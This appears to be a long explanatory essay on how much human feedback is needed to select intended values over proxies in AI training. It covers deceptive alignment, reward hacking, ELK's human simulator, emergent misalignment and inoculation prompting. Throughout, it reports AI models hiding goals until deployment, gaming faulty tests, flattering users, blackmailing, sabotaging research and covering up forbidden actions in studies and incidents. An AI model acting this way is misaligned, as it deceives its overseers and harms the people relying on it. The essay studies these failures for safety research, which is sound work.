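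A commenter also doubted the argument from evolution, because a mind's values depend on its experience as well as its inborn reward system, so a simple reward system can produce very complicated values. The number of features can at least be tested. According to the post, if human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve little after about 150 comparisons.

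Another estimate comes from a LessWrong discussion in which participants imagined asking a powerful AI for a plan to cure cancer. Many plans that worked might involve seizing resources or otherwise harming people. If only one plan in ten billion were acceptable to people, picking it out would take 33 bits.

Habryka, a LessWrong user, pointed out that people might need ten hours to evaluate each plan. Even if one in 100 million plans were good, finding a good one would take about 100,000 years. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, that people can give feedback before they see a perfect plan. They can say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is wrong, and a model can learn to predict their judgements. Researchers had already used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which it would hardly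 ever have done by chance.

Steinhardt agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000. He didn't despair over this, because he thought a method that could supply 100 bits might become expensive beyond that but was unlikely to hit a fundamental obstacle. Habryka doubted that comparisons would supply even 33 bits in a reasonable time if each took ten hours.

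Both could be right, depending on where in Steinhardt's range the number of bits falls. If people judged plans as reliably as OpenAI's labellers judged summaries, each comparison would provide about 0.16 bits. At ten hours per comparison, one person working full time would need about 30 years to provide 1,000 bits and about 3,000 years to provide 100,000. A team of 300 experts could provide 1,000 bits in under six weeks, but would need ten years to provide 100,000.

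## Which of several similar concepts the feedback selects

A label can help a learner choose between two concepts only if the concepts predict different labels. Suppose developers want a model to do what the user would want on reflection, but it could instead learn to do what raters approve of. The second is a *proxy concept*, meaning that it agrees with the intended concept on most training cases and differs elsewhere. Suppose also that these are the only two candidates and that the prior favours the proxy by 8 to 1, or 3 bits.

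When a user asks the model to convert a recipe to metric units, both concepts call for the same answer and give the resulting label the same probability, so the label doesn't change the odds between them. After a million such cases, the odds are still 8 to 1. The cases do rule out many other concepts, such as ignoring the user. Their labels could carry up to a million bits, but none of those bits would affect the choice between these two.

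Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes the same point about image recognition. If colour and shape always go together in the training images, a network can learn to sort by either one. Which one it learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of training to produce some solutions more readily than others.

Now suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound, and it isn't. On reflection the user would want to know, but raters give higher marks to encouragement. If careful labellers choose the honest answer in 90 per cent of such cases, a label for honesty has probability 0.9 under the intended concept and 0.1 under the proxy. It multiplies the odds by 9, which is 3.17 bits. One label in ten goes the other way and subtracts the same amount, so the average is

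0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.5 bits per case.

If raters label these cases by what they approve of, the same calculation applies with the concepts swapped, and each case adds about 2.5 bits of evidence for the proxy.

| Feedback | Odds, intended to proxy | Probability of the intended concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| A million agreeing cases | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| The same million, plus three labels for the honest answer | 729 to 8 | 99% |
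| The same million, plus three labels for encouragement | 1 to 5,832 | 0.02% |

Three labels can outweigh the million, but developers may have to collect many labels to get those three. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 for the intended concept takes about five labels on cases where the concepts disagree. If they disagree on one case in 10,000, developers who label cases at random will need about 50,000 labels to get those five.

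### When more feedback makes things worse

Wentworth doubted the plan in *Alignment By Default* partly because a learner might model how people produced the labels instead of what they value. Wentworth hoped the data would be too noisy for this, so that the learner would fall back on the model of human values it already had.

This could happen in the worked example if the prior is reversed. Suppose the prior favours the intended concept by 1,000 to 1, or 10 bits, because the pretrained model already represents it simply, while raters still label by approval. About four disagreeing cases would cancel this advantage. If one comparison in 10,000 is a disagreeing case, that would take about 40,000 comparisons. If the labels followed the raters' approval only 73 per cent of the time, each disagreeing case would provide 0.66 bits, and it would take about 150,000 comparisons.

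So the data has to be good enough to single out human values, but not so good that it reveals how people produced it. Wentworth accepted that this range might not exist. A commenter added that a model that predicts people well will also have concepts for what various groups *say* about values, and that these would fit the feedback better than the concept of human values would. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically the reason for the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for this step.

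If developers test several AIs and keep the ones that seem to behave well, they are selecting for seeming to behave well, so the problem remains. Wentworth expected the plan to fail mainly in this way, even if no AI tried to deceive anyone.

### Concepts that could win instead

Rater approval differs from the intended concept wherever raters are mistaken, hurried or easily flattered. To separate the two, developers need labels from someone who knows more than the raters do, such as an editor who planted an error in a report, or a user who can say six months later whether the advice was good. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) suggests that helpfulness may be easier to train than honesty, because graders can tell whether an AI finished its task but often can't tell whether it was honest.

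A model could also aim at the reward process itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding model trained on tests that contain mistakes. A model that cares only about correct code loses reward on the faulty tests, so training favours a model that tries to pass every test, including the faulty ones. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves exactly like one with the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo trains the model on documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that pursuing the grader's judgement conflicts with pursuing the intended objective.

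Developers can also credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. But a model that wants to keep its influence after training would refuse, as would a model with the intended goal, so the test can't distinguish those two.

Catching a model exploiting a faulty test doesn't reveal its motive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that the motive matters a great deal for what happens after training. A capable model motivated by reward could look for entirely new ways to get it, whereas a model with habits that suited its training tasks probably wouldn't.

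Feedback may also select the literal wording of an instruction instead of its intent. A specification that tells an AI to be honest may leave unclear whether a true but misleading statement counts as honest. Kokotajlo compares specifications to legal codes, which are far longer and still constantly need judges to interpret them. Developers could separate wording from intent by labelling cases in which following the wording would defeat its purpose. They would have to choose the labeller carefully, since an AI grader that checks answers against the specification may reward following the wording.

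The hardest rival goal to detect is one that good behaviour in training happens to serve. A model that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run might behave well so that its developers would deploy it, then pursue paperclips afterwards. Its behaviour could reveal this goal only when it believed it had a real opportunity to act on it. Developers can stage such opportunities, but the model may recognise them as tests.

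*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that most models that pursue a given objective do so because it serves some other, hidden aim. The number of possible hidden aims matters even if each one is very unlikely. Suppose a particular hidden aim takes 20 more bits to specify than the intended goal, which makes it about a million times less likely. A million such aims would together be as likely as the intended goal, and feedback couldn't reduce their combined share because they would all produce the same answers in training as the intended goal.

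This argument depends on a prior that nobody has measured. *The behavioral selection model* also gives reasons why training might work against hidden aims. A model with a distant goal needs extra computation to work out how behaving well serves that goal, and it may reveal the goal by mistaking a test for a real opportunity to pursue it.

In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that if human values are a natural concept, a model is unlikely to pursue a rough approximation of them. Hubinger replied that this is an argument against proxies but not against deception. A deceptive model has also learned the right concept, but as part of its knowledge of the world instead of its objective. Hubinger thought deception might even be more likely if Wentworth is right. Once a model knows what its training rewards, using that knowledge to pursue some other aim is arguably one of the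 simplest ways for it to score well.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied rater approval for an AI that knows more than its raters. In their example, an AI guarding a diamond in a vault predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some videos look good only because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI's predictor must represent this somehow, since it predicts the video correctly. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

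People can label answers reliably only in situations they understand, and two very different reporters do equally well in those situations. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is also when people would give the wrong label.

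Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 100,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong, and the simulator predicts every mistake. The translator can't predict which labels are wrong, only that about 1 in 1,000 are, so each mistake provides about 10 bits of evidence for the simulator, or about 1,000 bits in total. A prior of a million to one in favour of the translator would offset only about 20 bits. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the two reporters score identically in training even without them.

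"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for cases where the candidate concepts disagree and people can still label the answer correctly. For example, someone could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and label the result from inside knowledge. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people about more tricks, but the predictor might still learn about the world more efficiently than any assistant could explain it.

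They also tried to change the prior. A simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons, while a translator only needs to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. A penalty on description length should therefore favour the translator, at least while the predictor is simple. But the translation may need more bits as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could eventually be the shorter program. For a language model, the simulator may be short from the start, since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people would write.

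A penalty on computation time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The researchers found a way it could fail, but they couldn't rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would make it work. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could defeat this approach by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

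These counterexamples are all worst cases, because the researchers reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their report shows why good results on questions people can answer are weak evidence about results on questions they can't, but it doesn't show that real training would produce a human simulator.

### Preferences that no behaviour can reveal

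The diamond in the vault at least has a definite location. It is harder to say what a person really wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine what they want.

A person can be described as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always exists that ignores the values and produces that behaviour.

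Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, so the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably exclude them. The person might want nothing at all and act as they do regardless, want exactly what they do at every moment, or hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. Any pair that fits the person already determines π, and a short program can turn π into any of these three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation that fits. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

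Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any set of values what p would do with their opposite. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well can also be described as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Reversing both signs adds very few bits to the description, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. In terms of the worked example, they agree on every possible case, so observing more behaviour provides no bits for choosing between them.

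Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires an assumption about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative*. If people always chose what was best for them, their behaviour in enough different situations would reveal their preferences. A weaker assumption, that people usually choose better options over worse ones, is enough to rule out the possibility that the chess player wants to lose. But under this assumption, repeated mistakes look like preferences, so someone who keeps trying and failing to give up smoking would seem to want to smoke.

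Observers could correct for people's biases if they knew the size of each one, or if they trusted people's judgements about when someone is making a mistake. Because these judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

Assumptions about how a person reasons can help too. In one of the paper's examples, Alice calls in a poker game with an excellent hand that probably beats Bob's, though Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which by seeing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob, but they would have to assume that they had understood each part of her reasoning correctly.

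Language models have an advantage over the observer in the theorem. People's writing is full of regrets, excuses and complaints about other people's mistakes, so a pretrained model can learn how people normally interpret one another. Developers might then need only a short pointer to that way of interpreting people. They would still have to choose whose interpretation to use, because judgements about what is rational differ between cultures. Even people's accounts of their own values can change with the order in which questions are asked.

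### What could favour the intended concept

The intended concept may be the more natural one. In a review of Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes imagined someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets. You would assume they meant power outlets, although both examples also fit "places to keep a screwdriver away from". A strong prior like this can replace many labels, and it probably helps with familiar concepts such as kindness.

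Naturalness helps less when the goal is what the user would want on reflection. Byrnes thought that ten examples of what an ideal philosopher would value after long reflection wouldn't be enough for him to recognise the concept, and that "human values" in the everyday sense were full of contradictions. Competing concepts can also be natural. People understand approval very well, for example, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of the post, agreed that natural concepts could reduce the data needed to learn human values but pointed out that they couldn't reduce it to zero.

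Developers can also look for cases where the two concepts disagree. If the concepts differ on one case in 10,000, choosing those cases reduces the number of labels needed from 50,000 to five. This works well for ruling out literal instruction-following and reward-seeking, because developers can write an instruction with a known gap, or plant a loophole in a test, and know the correct answer in advance. It works for ruling out approval-seeking only where someone can find out the truth. It is least useful for ruling out a hidden aim, since a model that recognises the test will give the intended answer.

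In every case, someone has to think of the rival concept first. Repeated training on the results of such tests may also teach the model to behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Developers could put the distinction in writing by training the model on a sentence such as "Tell users about serious flaws in their plans, even when raters would prefer encouragement", which covers a whole class of cases. If the model treats this as 99 per cent reliable evidence about what its developers want, the sentence provides 6.6 bits. That would turn odds of 8 to 1 against the intended concept into about 12 to 1 in its favour.

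Those odds don't last if later feedback contradicts the explanation. On average, two rewarded cases of flattery would provide about 5 bits for the proxy, enough to put it ahead again. Developers can avoid some of these contradictions with *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions during training to match what the reward favours. If the instructions ask the model to pass the tests by any means, exploiting a faulty test is no longer evidence against following instructions. But developers can only do this if they at least suspect that the reward is faulty.

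An explanation can also fail when nothing contradicts it. A model with a hidden aim would learn from the explanation how its developers want it to behave, and could behave that way for its own reasons. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that reading a model's internal computations could help, because a model has less control over how its thoughts look there than over what it does. But these readings can be unreliable, and training against them may change the model's activations in ways that make the readings misleading, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

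## What fine-tuning experiments show about which concept is selected

When training data fits several concepts equally well, researchers can tell which one a model learned by testing it on cases where the concepts imply different behavior. The best-known result of this kind came from training models on computer code.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on simple programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that the resulting models expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, though nothing in the training data was obviously related to either. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

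Training on secure code did not make the models hostile. Neither did training on insecure code when the request presented it as teaching material. The models in that control learned to write nearly the same answers as the models that became hostile, so the answers alone can't explain the hostility.

The difference makes sense if training makes the assistant more like whoever would have given that answer to that request. Suppose a malicious programmer has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a conscientious one has a prior of 999 in 1,000. Given an ordinary request, the malicious programmer leaves a security hole half the time, and the conscientious one does so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each insecure answer therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 10, which is 3.3 bits, and after three such answers the two programmers are about equally likely. If a teacher has asked for insecure code to show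 a class, both programmers would write it, so the answers carry no information about which one is writing, and the odds are still 1 to 999 after 6,000 answers.

Real datasets of this kind are about that size. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers and 6,000 secure ones, and put a secret trigger in the requests paired with insecure answers. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger appeared and normal ones when it didn't. At 300 tokens per answer and 1 bit per token, 6,000 answers carry about 1.8 million bits, but nearly all of those concern the code, so the part that bears on the programmer's character must be far smaller.

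Such data also fits characters that aren't malicious. Someone who gives wrong answers to medical questions might be malicious or joking, and *The Persona Selection Model* predicts that training on such answers makes both characters more likely. How likely each becomes depends on the prior.

The trait a model picks up need not concern morality. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, and the training apparently made the assistant act like someone from that period. The developers of such a dataset might have wanted the model to learn only the bird names.

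*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the models' hostility to narrow fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training. Erosion may be part of the explanation, but on its own it should also have affected the models trained on teaching material. It also doesn't explain the answer of 38 states, which safety training had not been suppressing.

### Explaining the behaviour away

If context changes what an answer implies, developers can supply that context deliberately. Two research groups published experiments with this technique, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. They asked for the unwanted behaviour during training and left that instruction out afterwards. *The Persona Selection Model* compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

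Tan and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1 with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating at a task, and the third contained harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes instead didn't make the model misaligned.

Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases, though the models still gave them very occasionally. The models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it. The effect depended heavily on the wording. In the insecure-code experiment, a sentence about subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned code without errors did not. Instructions that mentioned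 malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

A simpler experiment shows more clearly which concept is selected. Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems so that two habits fit the data equally well, then tested the model on unrelated questions.

| Training answers | Instruction added during training | What the model did without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
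| Spanish, all in capitals | None | Spanish, in capitals |
| Spanish, all in capitals | Always speak Spanish | English, often in capitals |
| Spanish, all in capitals | Always use capitals | Spanish, almost never in capitals |
| Half Spanish, half French | None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Always speak Spanish, on the Spanish half | French |
| Half Spanish, half French | Always speak French, on the French half | Spanish |

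The answers are identical within each half of the table. A 28-character sentence repeated before each answer determines which habit the model learns.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. A model that is already likely to answer in Spanish needs little adjustment to do so, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behavior. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this explanation is equivalent to the one about characters, because an answer that every character would give after that instruction is unsurprising and gives no evidence about which character is speaking.

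To test the explanation, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" during this training worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish, although the sentence doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. An instruction can therefore work through an association the model learned earlier, but only if it is strong enough.

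### When a proxy fits every training case

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the contest between an intended concept and a proxy. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The model could therefore learn to predict the score partly from what the customer thought of the restaurant and partly from whether the review mentioned ambience. The test data reversed this pattern, so relying on ambience led to mistakes.

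With ordinary training, the model learned to rely on ambience and became less accurate. When the training instructions told it to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience, it relied on ambience much less after training. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

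In another experiment, Gemma 2B Instruct learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user always suggested the correct answer. The training answers agreed with the user and then worked through the problem. This data fit both "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right", and after ordinary training the model often agreed with users who were wrong. Most instructions saying that the user was correct reduced this, but they usually made the model slightly less accurate on the same kind of problem. An instruction to "respond" as if the user had the right answer was much less effective than one to "behave" that way.

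These experiments show directly that training can settle on a proxy even when the intended concept fits equally well. They also show that one sentence can reverse the outcome without correcting any labels. In a third experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained the Qwen-2-7B base model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before.

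Developers have to suspect a proxy before they can write such an instruction, but a rough description can be enough. Tan and colleagues largely disabled the secret trigger in their code experiment by telling the model that it was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared, without saying which token. Just telling it that it was evil worked much less well.

The model also has to respond to the description. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was the Qwen base model, where no instruction produced any cheating before training, but some still suppressed it afterwards. Those instructions might have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in a limited number of samples.

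*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports more trouble with emergent misalignment. Instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour at all, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. A well-behaved model may therefore be the hardest to inoculate.

Inoculation also does not remove the unwanted concept. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt that only described how the model writes code could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. They have no explanation for this. The inoculation instruction seems to change when the concept takes effect, and other prompts can still trigger it.

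### The same features before and after training

Researchers have also looked inside these models to see whether training creates the new character or draws on one that was already there. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that one feature controlled the misbehaviour more than any other. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning on a narrow task had apparently strengthened the model's representation of villains.

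Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moving the activations along one of these *persona vectors* produces the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shift the model along the same directions, which is good evidence that training and prompting act on the same thing. The vector for evil breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which all activate on pretraining text about those subjects.

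The ordinary assistant seems to have similar origins. Lu and colleagues (2025) identified an *Assistant Axis*, a direction with the assistant at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model the other way makes it lose its identity as an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the base versions of these models, before any post-training, where it appears to represent people who resemble the assistant.

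Similar results come from outside the study of character. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to abandon a failing line of reasoning and try another. A direction already present in the base model partly controlled this behavior. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including misaligned ones, with the same neurons in the base versions, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining.

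Marks and colleagues caution that some representations in post-trained models are new, and that these may be harder to interpret than the reused ones. If so, researchers would mostly find reuse because reused representations are the ones their tools can detect.

The evidence for reuse is still fairly strong, because changing these features changes behaviour. But the traits are mostly far apart. It's easy to tell a villain from a helpful professional, whereas the argument about feedback often depends on distinguishing concepts as close as what users would want on reflection and what they approve of. A sycophancy vector helps with that distinction where flattery is obvious, but it may not help with a model that flatters only when the user can't tell.

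### Trying to select a good character

If a model can draw on stories about villains, it might also draw on stories about good characters. Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how it acts, even without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so.

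Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the idea to good and bad behaviour by increasing the share of training documents that describe AIs behaving well or badly. On their multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act, models trained on bad examples chose the better option about 60 per cent of the time, against about 75 per cent for those trained on good ones.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly. Each set had about 340 million tokens. A third copy trained on neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden the differences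 between them.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On most of seven conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, while the copy trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

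OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI behaviour more prominent, however the characters behaved. If so, the training selected something like "this is a situation about alignment" instead of "behave like the AI in the story". More bits probably wouldn't have helped much, because at 1 to 3 bits per token, each set already carried between 340 million and a billion bits. However, OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that other kinds of document might work better.

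Anthropic had more success with a different mixture. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before further training, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. The table shows the results of training it on different data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
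| No further training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every example in the second row, the AI did the right thing in a situation very like the test, but training on these examples barely helped. The AI often ignored the unethical option without discussing it, so the examples could equally well have come from an AI that cared about honesty or from one that hadn't considered cheating. The second possibility became much less likely when the AI explained its choice.

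Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though it was always the user who faced the dilemma. It also produced the best result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on such audits. This is about as clear as behavioural evidence can be that models learned different things from two datasets that gave similar results on one test.

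The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19 per cent. So most of the advice's effect came from judgements the model could already make when shown the relevant part of the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues also describe the reverse of inoculation. If the instructions tell the AI to stop at nothing to reach its goals but the training answer is still good, misalignment falls further. Fewer characters would behave well after such an instruction, so each example is stronger evidence for a character that does.

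In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary conversations that had become difficult. The model learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer transcripts containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model trained on transcripts could learn either that the facts are true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

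The documents didn't fully connect the constitution with the assistant. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. Training had selected, in part, a fact about a character called Claude, which the model did not always apply to its own situation.

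It's hard to say why Anthropic's documents carried over so much better than the ones OpenAI tested. Anthropic's described one character in detail and often gave its reasons, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios about many AIs. The models, the later training and the tests also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Anthropic's results also leave some bad behaviour unexplained. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

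### How far the good results carry over

Seven months after those results, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team's view is a general judgement, not a measurement, but the team investigates such failures in current models, whereas Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older ones.

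Recent experiments give mixed evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, to longer conversations with an auditor and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well.

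These were all failures someone had already described and built a test for. A year after the original blackmail experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found four more in leading models, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Lindsey's judgement and the agents' success are compatible if training generalises well across versions of a known problem but poorly to problems nobody has thought to include.

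Supporters of the pointer view can claim that selecting a concept takes little data. A few thousand examples, or one sentence added to each example, changed how models behaved in situations far from the training data, and the models drew the rest of the behavior from pretraining. If fine-tuning had to build each character from the examples alone, data about bird names could not have produced a nineteenth-century view of the United States.

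Critics can claim that a small amount of feedback can also select a concept by accident. Developers who fine-tune a model on unusual opinions about music have no reason to expect a hostile assistant, and they would discover the hostility only by asking it about other topics. Even people who tried to teach good behaviour got different results from examples that looked equally good, and they needed a separate audit to detect the difference.

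These experiments don't yet give either side much evidence about the hardest cases, because most of them compare characters that anyone could tell apart. The experiment that comes closest to separating honesty from approval used a 2-billion-parameter model that agreed too readily about arithmetic, and the researchers knew the right answer to every question.

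## How exact the selection must be, and whether it lasts

A model that ends up with the intended goal instead of a similar one can still get the details wrong, and later training can change its goal. The two sides disagree about how much either problem would matter.

### The price of precision

A goal might include a weight between 0 and 1 for how much honesty counts in a decision. Choosing that weight in steps of 1/8 takes 3 bits, since there are eight steps to choose from, and halving the step takes one more bit. Specifying d independent weights in steps of ε takes d × log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving the step takes d more bits. Nayebi's bound contains the same logarithm.

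These bits are only enough to write the weights down. Learning the weights from noisy feedback takes many more, because the error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The table shows both numbers for a goal with 20 weights.

| Step size | Bits to write down 20 weights | Noisy labels, as a multiple of the first row |
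|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 60 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 80 | 4 |
| 1/128 | 140 | 256 |
| 1/1,024 | 200 | 16,384 |

If 1,000 comparisons were enough for the first row, the last row would take more than 16 million. So a precise goal can be very hard to find with ratings alone, even if its description is short.

### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is about missing a value entirely, which is worse than capturing it imprecisely. He imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.

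Leaving something out of an AI's goal can do much more damage than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose an AI divides its resources among 20 things that people value equally, and the value of the result is the geometric mean of the 20 amounts. If the AI gives one of them half the weight it deserves, people lose about 1 per cent of the possible value. If the goal omits that thing entirely, they lose all of it, because the AI spends nothing on it and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

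The damage depends on whether other things can make up for the missing one. If the value of the result is instead the sum of the square roots of the amounts, leaving one thing out lowers that value by only about 2.5 per cent. Boredom looks more like the first case, since no amount of pleasure seems to make up for a total lack of variety. Adding a missing value may take few bits if the model already has the concept, but someone has to notice that it's missing.

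In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, asked how human-like an AI's motives need to be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, that such an AI's ideal world would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI would get the world it wanted. Carlsmith thinks this repeats the fragility argument, with "strange" replacing "not exactly right".

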